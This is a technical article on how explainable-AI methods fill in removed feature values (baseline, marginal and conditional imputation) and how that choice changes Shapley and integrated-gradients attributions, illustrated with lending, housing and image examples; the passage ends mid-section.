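# The imputation problem in explainable AI: how filling in missing feature values distorts explanations

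## Why removing a feature means inventing a value

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that aims to give people reasons for a model's output. Many of its methods remove part of the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. But most models cannot run on an input with a missing value, so the method has to fill the gap, and the value it uses affects which parts of the input look important. This is the imputation problem. Imputation is the statistical term for filling in a missing value. Statisticians usually use it for data that was incomplete when they received it, such as a patient file with no blood pressure, whereas explanation methods deliberately remove values that were present.

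A model here is a function f that turns a list of inputs into a number, such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. Each input, such as an applicant's income, a word in an email or a patch of an image, is called a feature. In a simple model, the formula shows what each feature does. If a score is 3 times income plus 2 times age, each extra unit of income adds 3 to the score. This isn't possible when a model has thousands of decision trees or millions of neural-network weights, or when a vendor keeps it secret. Such models are called black boxes because an outsider can feed them inputs and record outputs but can't work out the reasons for those outputs by inspection.

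An attribution is the number an explanation method gives a feature for its share in one prediction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) uses the example of loan applications, where attributions measure how much each feature influenced the decision on one applicant.

Attributions can reveal faults that accuracy figures hide. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Their explanation method, LIME, gave credit to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism", so the classifier had learned a coincidence in the dataset. Such a finding is useful only if the credit reflects the model rather than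 whatever the method put in place of the words it removed.

### Keep some features, impute the rest

Occlusion is the most literal way to remove part of an image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded an image classifier's output at every position. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". They concluded that the network locates the object instead of relying on the surroundings. That seems right, but the square replaced the face's pixel values with grey ones. The network computed its output from a picture of a dog with a grey square where its face should be, and some of the drop may come from the strangeness of that picture.

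LIME removes many features at once. For an image, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out a random selection of them and runs the model on the result. It repeats this many times (Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 runs in a timing test), then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches were greyed out, giving more weight to runs where the image stayed close to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. For text, LIME leaves out words. This is about as harmless as a replacement can be if the model works from word counts, because a count of zero is ordinary input.

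Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and several other methods all explain a prediction as the sum of a starting value and one number for each feature that is present. Their own method, SHAP, chooses those numbers using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, then found the same routine in 26 methods. All of them keep some features at their real values, remove the others, run the model and compare. They named the family removal-based explanations and showed that three choices pin down each member: how to remove features, which output to watch, and how to condense the results for many different kept sets (the features left at their real values) into one summary. In their classification a few well-known methods look like this:

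| Method | How it removes features | Output it watches | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Removes one feature at a time |
| LIME for images | Sets them to a default, such as grey | One prediction | Fits a linear model |
| SHAP | Averages over conditional or marginal draws | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | Averages over marginal draws | Error over a whole dataset | Removes one feature at a time |

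Any choice in one column can be combined with any choice in the others, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way.

Invented values enter an explanation through the choice of how to remove a feature. A model f with two features has an output for (1, 0) and for (1, 1) but none for (1, nothing). To get one, a method needs a second function that accepts any subset of the features and agrees with f when none is missing. Many such functions exist, and f does not determine which one to use. Covert and colleagues also require that the result not depend on the removed values. Some popular techniques fail this requirement. A mountain in a photograph is still recognisable after that part of the image is blurred. LIME for tables replaces a category with one that differs from the real value, so the real value still affects the result.

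### The value function and the Shapley value

The set of all features is D = {1, …, d}, the input being explained is x, and the kept set S can be any subset of D, including the empty set and D itself. The value function v(S) is the model's output, or its average output, when only the features in S keep their real values.

The notation comes from cooperative game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company whose profit v(S) depends on which employees S come to work. The problem is how to pay each employee for their contribution when some are useful only if others are there. The company has a profit for every possible set of employees, but a model has an output only for the complete list of features. Chen, Covert and colleagues therefore write that "machine learning models are not coalitional games by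 default", and someone has to define v for the incomplete sets.

Once v is there, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every kept set S that leaves i out. The square bracket is the change in v when i joins S. In the fraction, |S| is the number of features in S, and the exclamation mark is the factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). If all the features arrive in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). With three features, the empty set and the set of both other features each get weight 1/3, and the two sets with a single feature get 1/6 each. So φᵢ is the average change in v when i arrives, over all orders.

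The attributions always add up to v(D) − v(∅), where ∅ means that no features are kept. Under any of the imputations defined below, v(D) is f(x), because nothing is missing, while v(∅) is the output when every value is a replacement. The choice of replacement therefore determines the total credit divided among the features.

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes v gets nothing, and when two games are added together, so are the shares. People often cite the theorem as the reason to prefer SHAP to its rivals. Sundararajan and Najmi object that the theorem takes v as given, and that researchers have used different functions for v and obtained very different attributions, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". That is slightly too strong, since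 the theorem still rules out other ways of dividing the credit once v is fixed, although it gives no basis for choosing v.

### Three ways to fill the gap

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the three imputations that matter most as averages of the model's output over a distribution of replacement values. The three differ only in which distribution they use. In the formulas below, x with subscript S stands for the kept values, and S with a bar stands for the removed features.

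Baseline imputation takes every replacement from one fixed input b, which might be all zeros, an average record or a black image:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\;b_{\bar S})$$

Marginal imputation picks a record X at random from a set of real records, the background data, and copies its values for the removed features into the input. It repeats this and averages the outputs (𝔼 is the average):

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\;X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

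The kept values have no influence on which record comes up, so an applicant's real age can end up next to a stranger's years of work experience. Conditional imputation takes the same average, but only over records that agree with the applicant on every kept feature:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\;X_{\bar S})\;\big|\;X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Much of the literature uses "interventional" for marginal and "observational" for conditional imputation.

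SHAP has contained both the conditional and the marginal definition from the start. Lundberg and Lee noted that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values and defined v(S) as the conditional average. They then assumed that the features are independent to make the calculation manageable, which turns the conditional average into the marginal one. Almost a decade later, papers still disagree about which definition is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional definition as standard in the field, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), from the same month, describes the marginal one as dominant. Marginal imputation has the stronger claim to being standard in software. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026),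 recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, use it by default.

### One applicant, four explanations

The three definitions give different results even in a very small example. A lender's model scores applicants by the formula f(x₁, x₂) = 10x₁, where x₁ is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 for someone who owns a home and 0 otherwise. The model takes x₂ as an input, but x₂ doesn't affect the score. The two features are correlated among the lender's applicants. The pairs (1, 1) and (0, 0) each have probability 0.4, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have probability 0.1, so half of all applicants have a high income and half own a home.

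The applicant to explain is (1, 1), with a score of 10. Two features can arrive in only two orders, so the Shapley formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{2\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})\bigr]$$

Two of the four values are the same under every imputation. If income keeps its real value, the score is 10 regardless of the value used for home ownership, so v({1}) = v({1,2}) = 10. The imputations differ only on the two kept sets that lack income.

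With baseline (0, 0), the replacement income is 0, so v(∅) = f(0, 0) = 0 and v({2}) = f(0, 1) = 0. With baseline (1, 1), the replacements equal the applicant's own values, so v(∅) and v({2}) are both 10. Marginal imputation draws an income at random from all applicants, half of whom have a high income. That gives v(∅) = 0.5 × 10 = 5, and v({2}) is also 5 because the draw doesn't depend on whether this applicant owns a home. Conditional imputation draws only from applicants who share the kept feature values. When no features are kept, that includes all applicants, so v(∅) is again 5. When home ownership is kept, it includes only home owners. They make up 0.5 of all applicants, and home owners with a high income make up 0.4, so v({2}) = (0.4 / 0.5) × 10 = 8.

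| Imputation | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1,2}) | φ₁ (income) | φ₂ (home) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Baseline (1, 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 5 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

For the last row, φ₁ = ½(10 − 5) + ½(10 − 8) = 3.5 and φ₂ = ½(8 − 5) + ½(10 − 10) = 1.5.

The arithmetic in the table is correct, and each row makes sense as a comparison. This applicant scores 10 points more than someone with a low income and no home, all because of income. There is no difference to explain between this applicant and another homeowner with the same income. The applicant scores 5 points more than the average applicant, and income accounts for all 5 if the question is which input the formula uses. But if the question is how much each fact helps an observer predict the score, owning a home gets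 some of the credit, because it raises the expected score from 5 to 8 before the observer learns anything about income.

Conditional imputation gives home ownership credit only because the two features are correlated. If all four pairs had probability 0.25, v({2}) would have been 5 and the conditional row would have matched the marginal one. Sarpong and Commey state that, in general, the two definitions agree only when the features are independent. They can also agree by chance for a particular model and input. The credit each feature gets also depends on how the values are summarized. Under conditional imputation, an occlusion-style comparison, which removes one feature at a time from the complete input, would give income 10 − 8 = 2 and home ownership 10 − 10 = 0.

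The problem also arises when the model uses every feature. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the product x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly between the features, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂. They call this "disagreement without error".

### Estimating badly and choosing differently

Real explanations also contain estimation error. Suppose the lender uses marginal imputation with only ten background records, and six of the ten happen to have a high income. Then v(∅) and v({2}) both come out as 6 instead of 5, and the attributions as (4, 0) instead of (5, 0). More records will bring the two values back towards 5. They won't close the gap between (5, 0) and (3.5, 1.5), because marginal and conditional imputation define v(S) differently. If the lender wants to know what the formula uses, conditional imputation answers a different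 question, even when it is computed correctly.

Chen and colleagues build their survey of 24 algorithms on this separation and show that estimation is much harder for some definitions than for others. Baseline imputation needs no estimate, since one run of the model gives v(S) exactly. For the marginal average, a random sample of records gives an unbiased estimate that improves as the sample grows. Conditional imputation needs records that match the kept values, and these may not exist. In Chen and colleagues' example, hardly anyone else in the data will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so the average for a person of that height may rest on that person's record alone. Practical methods accept near matches or train another model to produce the replacements, but it is difficult to check how good these approximations are outside artificial data.

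Sundararajan and Najmi show how badly this can fail when each of an applicant's values is unique in the data. The first feature added to the kept set leaves the applicant's own record as the only match, so that feature gets all the credit and later ones get none. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same attribution, regardless of the model. It is debatable which sort of error this is. The calculation is exact if the records on file are the whole population of interest. Usually, though, they are a sample from a larger population, and the result is a very poor estimate.

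An experiment that compares imputations has to separate differences caused by the imputation from differences caused by the approximation. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* for eight definitions of v(S), using data on credit, fraud and other risks. They trained the same kind of fast approximating model for each definition, so that the remaining differences should come from the definitions. The control was imperfect, because the approximation gave the same top feature as a slower reference calculation about 90% of the time for a zero baseline, 80% for marginal imputation and 63% for conditional imputation. The conditional results therefore still contain a fair amount of noise.

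They then showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, across 3,735 case reviews. None of the eight definitions of v(S) reliably made decisions more accurate, but several made people more confident. With conditional explanations, the odds of reporting higher confidence were 1.58 times the odds with no explanation. With marginal explanations, they were 1.11 times as high, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

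### The rival views

Sundararajan and Najmi want every explanation to name one fixed reference and compare the input with it. Defenders of marginal imputation draw replacements without regard to the kept values, so that a feature gets credit only if the model uses it. Those who favor conditional imputation choose replacements that fit the kept values, so that the model never runs on an input that could not occur. Others would use causal knowledge to decide which replacements are allowed, although Chen and colleagues point out that such knowledge is unavailable in most applications. Some researchers would instead train the model to accept inputs with gaps. Others would avoid imputed values altogether, and *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives this position some support by advising against Shapley-based explanations in all but a few narrow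 settings.

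## Compare with a fixed reference

People often ask for an explanation because they expected a different result. An applicant rejected by a bank wants to know why the answer wasn't yes. Someone whose house gets a low valuation wants to know why a similar house nearby is worth more. Both questions compare two cases, and the argument for a baseline is that the explainer should state the second case explicitly. The attributions then divide up f(x) − f(b), the difference between the outputs for the input x and the baseline b. Anyone who doubts the comparison can look at b and object to it.

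An average over background data is harder to check in this way. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, describe a model of house prices in King County, Washington. For one house, marginal imputation took about $183,000 off the predicted price for a building grade of 6 and $97,000 for a floor area of 1,360 square feet. The reader can't tell from these figures which grade or floor area would have led to no deduction.

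Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose b as an advantage. A refused applicant can finish high school but can't become younger. If the lender gives the baseline the applicant's own age, age gets no credit, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can act on. But a lender could also use this freedom to hide the effect of age. If being 61 cost the applicant 20 points, a baseline who is also 61 removes those 20 points from the explanation. The lender therefore has to publish the baseline along with the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi concede that choosing and interpreting a baseline takes effort, and that sometimes no candidate is compelling.

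### Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients

Baseline Shapley is their name for the Shapley value when every replacement comes from b. Shapley's theorem leaves v open, so they restate its four conditions for the model f itself. For example, if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. Interchangeable features get equal attributions if their values are equal in x and equal in b. Sundararajan and Najmi then add two conditions:

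- A change of units or of zero point, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions alone, provided that x, b and f all change with it.
- If raising a feature never lowers the output, raising its value in x never lowers its attribution.

Given some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets all six. The proof extends a uniqueness result from economics about splitting the cost of a service among users with different demands. That result covers only costs that start from zero demand and never fall as demand grows. Sundararajan and Najmi bring any reasonably smooth model into this form in two steps. First, they shift and flip features so that the baseline is zero and no input value is negative, which the condition on units allows. Then they write f as the difference between two functions that never decrease, and the condition on weighted sums lets them subtract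 one set of attributions from the other.

This is a better argument than citing Shapley's theorem, because a user can judge the six conditions without first accepting a definition of v. But the result holds for every b, so it doesn't help the user choose one.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan published with Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan in 2017, needs a baseline too. Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its real value in one jump. Integrated gradients moves all the features together along a straight line from b to x, and adds up how sensitive the output is to each of them on the way:

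$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the fraction is the slope of the output in feature i at that point on the line. In practice, a program averages the slope over, for example, 100 points. The method requires a model with usable slopes, which rules out decision trees. For a yes-or-no output, the slope is zero almost everywhere, and Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) found in *OperatorSHAP* that every attribution was zero too.

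The two methods can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi take f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1) with baseline (0, 0), which leaves an output of 216 to divide between the features. Feature 1 alone produces 125 and feature 2 alone produces 1. Baseline Shapley therefore gives feature 1 the average of 125 and 216 − 1, which is 170, and gives feature 2 the remaining 46. Along the straight line, the slope is the same for both features and averages 36, so integrated gradients gives them 5 × 36 = 180 and 1 × 36 = 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs. Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness result, with this proportionality replacing the last condition in the list.

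The smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), separates the methods more sharply. At the same input, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₂, which is the smaller one all along the line. Baseline Shapley gives each feature 0.5, since neither can lift the minimum alone. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5 for this case, which doesn't follow from their definition.)

### What counts as nothing

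Most users want b to stand for the absence of information. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) discuss the assumption about missingness behind each common choice of b.

| Baseline | What stands for "nothing" | Where this goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0 | 0 may be an ordinary, informative value |
| Mean | The average record | The average of categories, such as half male and half female, describes nobody |
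| Black image | No light | Black pixels can't get credit |
| Blurred image | The same picture without fine detail | Smooth areas hardly change, so they get little credit |
| Noise | Random pixel values | Results vary from one draw to the next |
| Furthest record | The most different case in the data | Every input has a different and extreme comparison |
| Another real case | Nothing is absent; the two cases differ | Features on which they agree get no credit |

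Zero is the usual default, and its meaning depends on how someone happened to code the data. Chen and colleagues show this by explaining a linear model's prediction for a man, based on his height, weight and gender. One version codes men as 0 and women as 1. The other reverses the coding and adjusts the coefficients so that both versions make the same prediction for everyone. With an all-zero baseline, gender gets an attribution of 0 in the first version and −10 in the second.

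The two explanations differ because they compare the man with different people. The first version of the model adds 10 for a woman, while the second starts from a constant that is 10 higher and subtracts 10 for a man. In the first, a zero in the gender column means "man", so he matches the baseline and his gender gets an attribution of 0. In the second, zero means "woman", and his gender gets −10 because he scores 10 less than she would. If half the population is male, a mean baseline gives −5 under either coding, but it compares him with someone whose gender value is halfway between man and woman.

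This example doesn't violate the condition on units, which requires the baseline to change along with the data, so a man in the baseline has to stay a man after recoding. The problem arises when people recode the data but leave the baseline at zero out of habit.

Black baseline images have a related weakness, which Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee analyse for integrated gradients. If a pixel is black in both the photograph and the baseline, the factor xᵢ − bᵢ in the formula is 0, so the attribution is 0 however the model uses that pixel. Baseline Shapley also gives 0, because replacing black with black changes nothing. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) shows the effect on a photograph of a ski mask, where the dark mask receives almost no attribution for the label "ski mask".

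That result is defensible as a comparison with an all-black picture, which has the same pixels there, but hardly anyone who asks why the classifier recognised a ski mask has that comparison in mind. Changing the baseline's colour only changes which pixels are overlooked. With a white baseline, white pixels get no credit, and Chen and colleagues point out that a mean baseline lowers the importance of any region that looks like the mean.

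### The search for a neutral baseline

If no input value means "nothing" by itself, the model's output might be used to define the baseline. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (Izzo, Lipani et al., 2020) proposes a baseline at which the model's output is exactly the user's decision threshold, for example a 50% probability of default. The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant and that threshold.

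Many inputs lie on the threshold, so Izzo and colleagues add a fairness rule that sets every feature to the same percentile p of its own distribution, or to 1 − p if higher values lower the output. For a network with a single layer, a program raises p from 0 until the output reaches the threshold. Under their assumptions, the output rises continuously from its lowest possible value to its highest, so it must reach the threshold at some p. Deeper networks are harder, so they treat them as chains of single-layer networks and search backwards from the output. This yields a collection of baselines, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

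They compared the neutral baseline with zero, the mean, draws from real records and the furthest record. They used 100 artificial datasets, each with five independent features, and a dataset of 29,351 credit-card clients with 23 features. In one test, they removed features step by step and measured how far the model was from undecided. Only the neutral baseline brought this distance steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. Reaching zero was expected, because they had chosen the baseline to make the model undecided.

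In their other, less circular test, they replaced the top-ranked features with averages, retrained the model and measured how much accuracy it lost. Draws from real records did best on the artificial data, and the neutral baseline did best on the credit-card data. Izzo and colleagues conclude that the two methods rank features equally well. The neutral baseline's advantage is that it gives a total the user can interpret.

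*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) also defines "nothing" by the output, but for image classifiers with many classes. Its reference is the prediction that gives every class the same probability. With two classes this is the 50% point again, but *FRInGe* finds the matching input differently. It starts from the photograph and changes it in small steps that should each bring the prediction closer to uniform. It adds up the slopes along the way, as integrated gradients does. The path ends at a baseline image, so nobody has to pick one.

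Martino and Tschiatschek tested FRInGe on six classifiers against ten other methods. Its clearest success was on a score that measures how well the size of the attributions matches the rise in the model's confidence as pixels are restored to a blurred picture. FRInGe had the highest average on this score for five of the six classifiers. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for ordinary integrated gradients and 0.577 for a variant that follows a path of increasing blur. On the more common scores, which depend mainly on the ranking of the pixels, the blur variant did best of the ten other methods and beat FRInGe on ResNet-18 by 0.563 to 0.492. Martino and Tschiatschek suspect that the test favours the blur variant because the test also uses blur.

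It is doubtful that the end point is neutral. The steps may stop before the prediction is uniform, and the attributions then explain the difference from that stopping point. Changes too small for people to see can also alter a classifier's prediction, so Martino and Tschiatschek add smoothing, which makes the path depend on the smoothing settings. A uniform prediction shows that the classifier has no preference, but the picture may still contain plenty of information.

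Other researchers have used generative models, which turn random noise into realistic pictures, to look for better baselines. They run the model backwards to find the noise that corresponds to a photograph, use that noise as the baseline, and follow the model's curved path back to the photograph. This changes both the baseline and the path. Changing the baseline changes the total credit, whereas a different path between the same two endpoints can only move credit between features.

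Kavak and Wachinger took the combination apart. They used 3,500 photographs from three datasets, two classifiers and nine quality measures, and ran each of two generators in four versions:

- the full curved path
- a straight line from the same noise
- a straight line from noise that belonged to a different photograph
- a straight line from ordinary random noise, with no generator at all

Each comparison between two versions produced 48 statistical tests per generator. For the first generator, straightening the path improved the result in 33 tests and worsened it in 3. For the second, it improved the result in 10 and worsened it in 13, so the curved path may help slightly there, although the paper's answer to the question in its title is an unqualified "no". Swapping the noise between photographs improved the result in 33 of 96 tests and worsened it in 7, which is hard to reconcile with the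 idea that each picture needs its own baseline. Ordinary noise did better than the first generator in 40 tests and worse in none, and did better than the second in 23 and worse in 5.

Averaging over 16 random noise images gave the best results, ranking first among 15 methods on seven of the nine measures, though this is no longer a comparison with a single reference. One measure was the correlation between the credit given to a random group of pixels and the drop in output when those pixels are removed. It was 0.207 for the averaged noise and 0.024 for integrated gradients with a black baseline. Both correlations are low, but the second is close to zero. However, the tests replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training pictures, so they depend on a baseline too. That colour is near the middle of the noise, which may help the noise, just as testing with blur helped the blur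 baseline.

### Equal scores, different maps

Stiller and colleagues warn about choosing a baseline by its score. They study explanations of neural operators, networks that predict physical processes such as heat or fluid flow from a map of starting conditions. For heat, a zero baseline makes sense because it means no heat. For fluid seeping through rock, the input is a map of permeability, so setting a cell to zero to "remove" it turns it into a wall that blocks the flow.

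They computed Shapley attributions for the rock problem with a zero baseline and again with the average of each map, using 30 test inputs, three output locations for each and 1,024 cells. The median correlation between the two sets was −0.24. On a second problem, about a substance that diffuses and sticks to a surface, it was −0.02. Yet their explainer scored well with either baseline. On the rock problem, its attributions accounted for 95% of the variation in v(S) with the zero baseline and 98.5% with the mean. Both scores can be high even when the attributions disagree, because each score measures the fit to the v(S) that its own baseline defines. A good fit shows that the explanation was calculated well, but not whether the comparison was sensible. They recommend reporting the baseline with the attributions, and using a mean where zero is physically impossible.

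Xu and colleagues use another real case as the reference instead of looking for a neutral one. Estate agents do the same when they value a house by comparing it with similar ones that sold recently. In the paper's example, the house is 430 square feet smaller than the comparable house, which lowers its value by $27,000. Its traffic-noise rating is two levels lower, which adds $38,000. A buyer can check both differences by visiting the two houses.

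They also report steadier results with pairwise comparison. Over 500 pairs of houses, its estimate of the value of an extra square foot had a standard deviation of $139, compared with $239 for marginal imputation. Randomly chosen pairs gave $135, so the similarity of the paired houses didn't cause the difference. The marginal figure was also calculated differently, by subtracting one explanation from another. A pairwise explanation took 0.08 seconds and marginal imputation took 1.83, but a zero baseline also took 0.08 seconds, as any single baseline would.

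The argument for using a similar house as the reference therefore depends on whether people understand the comparison and whether the mixed inputs are realistic. However, an unusual house may have no close match. And if both houses are in the same expensive neighbourhood, the explanation attributes none of the price to the neighbourhood, even if it accounts for most of it. That is correct when explaining why one house is cheaper than the other, but misleading when explaining why the house costs so much.

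### Two comparison groups in US lending rules

Lenders in the United States already face this choice. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to give an applicant the main reasons for a refusal. For lenders that use a scoring system, the official commentary describes two acceptable ways of finding those reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or below the average of all applicants. The commentary also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to either.

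The two groups can produce different reasons. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and the pass mark is 100. An applicant scores 70.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 35 | 45 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| Level of debt | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 17 | 2 | 25 | 10 |
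| Total | 70 | 102 | 32 | 115 | 45 |

If we compare a rejected applicant with people who only just passed, the main reason for the rejection is debt. Many of those people also have a mediocre payment record, and they passed because they owe little. If we compare the same person with all applicants, the main reason is the payment record. Someone given the first explanation will pay off a loan, while someone given the second will concentrate on paying bills on time.

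The first comparison seems more useful to an applicant who wants to be accepted next time, because closing its two largest gaps brings the score to exactly 100. The second better shows how the applicant differs from the lender's usual customers. If a letter lists only "level of debt" or "payment record", the applicant can't tell which comparison the lender made.

Because this scorecard only adds up points, each shortfall is also a Shapley attribution with the sign reversed. The lender gets the same result whether it compares the applicant with the group's average points or with each member in turn and then averages the results. When factors interact, as they do in most machine-learning models, the two calculations give different results, so the lender has to choose whether to compare the applicant with one average person or with many real people.

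## Draw replacements independently of the kept values

Marginal imputation compares an applicant with many real people. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed that its attributions are the average of the attributions against each background record taken as a single baseline:

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\phi_i(x;b)$$

Here B is the background data, |B| is the number of records in it, and φᵢ(x; b) is the Baseline Shapley attribution of feature i with baseline b. The marginal attribution equals the average of these baseline attributions because the marginal v(S) is an average of the baseline v(S) over the same records. The Shapley formula takes a sum of differences between these values with fixed weights, so averaging before or after applying it gives the same result. In the lender example, comparisons with the low-income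 half of applicants give (10, 0) and those with the other half give (0, 0), which average to the marginal result, (5, 0).

Averaging over many baselines also reduces a problem with a black baseline, which gives dark pixels little credit because replacing them with black barely changes them. When Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a classifier of small photographs using 1,000 random training images as baselines, dark pixels got a large share of the credit.

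A feature that the model ignores gets zero in every comparison, so it gets zero on average. For this reason people call marginal imputation "true to the model" and conditional imputation "true to the data", terms that *LLpowershap*, a paper on feature selection, also records. People disagree about whether an ignored feature should always get zero, but an auditor checking whether a program uses an applicant's age wants that result.

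### Setting a value and observing it

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) defends marginal imputation using causal theory, which distinguishes observing a value from setting it. A lender that learns an applicant owns a home should raise its estimate of that person's income. But if a clerk types "owner" into the housing field of a randomly chosen application, the income field doesn't change.

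They first distinguish the person's attributes from the numbers entered into the program. The two normally match, but they can differ because anyone with access to the program can enter a different number.

Next, they treat the program's input values as causes of its output, which is correct however the attributes are related in the world. For example, a disease causes symptoms, but in a program that predicts the disease from the symptoms, the symptom fields cause the output. The output Y is the program's prediction, so the argument holds whether or not the patient is actually ill.

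The last step is that no input field affects another. Each one takes its value from the corresponding attribute of the person, so overwriting some fields leaves the distribution of the others untouched. Judea Pearl, who developed this branch of causal theory, writes do(X = x) for setting X to x. If a program sets the kept features to the applicant's values, its average output is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\sum_z f(x_S,z)\,P\bigl(X_{\bar S}=z\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr)$$

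where z runs over all combinations of values for the removed features. Since setting the kept fields doesn't change the others, the probability on the right is just P(X_S̄ = z), and the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\sum_z f(x_S,z)\,P(X_{\bar S}=z)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

This is the marginal v(S). Conditional imputation uses P(X_S̄ = z | X_S = x_S), the probability of z among people who have the kept values. For the lender, typing "owner" into random applications gives an average score of 5, while averaging the scores of actual owners gives 8.

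The argument requires very little causal knowledge. Its only causal claim is that a program's inputs determine its output, so we don't need to know whether income leads to home ownership or age leads to both. But the applicant can't use it to predict what would happen if they bought a home, and the overwritten application may describe a person who could not exist.

I think the argument does establish what marginal imputation measures.

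It does not show that a feature can only be removed by overwriting it. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, which develops a conditional method, accepts the causal reading of marginal imputation and treats the marginal and conditional definitions as answers to different questions.

### Draw the removed values together

Setting one field breaks its link with the other fields, but that is no reason to break the links among the others. Janzing and colleagues therefore draw all the removed values from their joint distribution. In practice, the program copies them from a single background record. Drawing each removed value separately, such as the housing field from one record and the mortgage payment from another, can produce a tenant with a mortgage.

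Drawing the replacements together or separately also changes v(S). Suppose a model multiplies two features that are always equal, and both are 1 for half the population and 0 for the rest. If the program removes both features and draws their replacements together, both are 1 half the time, so the product averages 0.5. If it draws them separately, both are 1 only a quarter of the time, so the product averages 0.25.

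Drawing replacement values jointly doesn't help when related columns are split between the kept and replaced sets. Many models store a category such as marital status as several yes-or-no columns. If an explainer keeps the applicant's "married" column and takes the "single" column from someone else, the resulting applicant can be both married and single. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by treating marital status as one feature and having the model create the columns after imputation.

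### A test with a built-in answer

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two imputations in experiments on linear models. For a linear model with coefficients αⱼ, the difference between one prediction and the average prediction splits into one term per feature:

$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=\sum_j \alpha_j\bigl(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j]\bigr)$$

They took each term, the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, as the correct attribution and measured how far the Shapley values under each imputation were from it.

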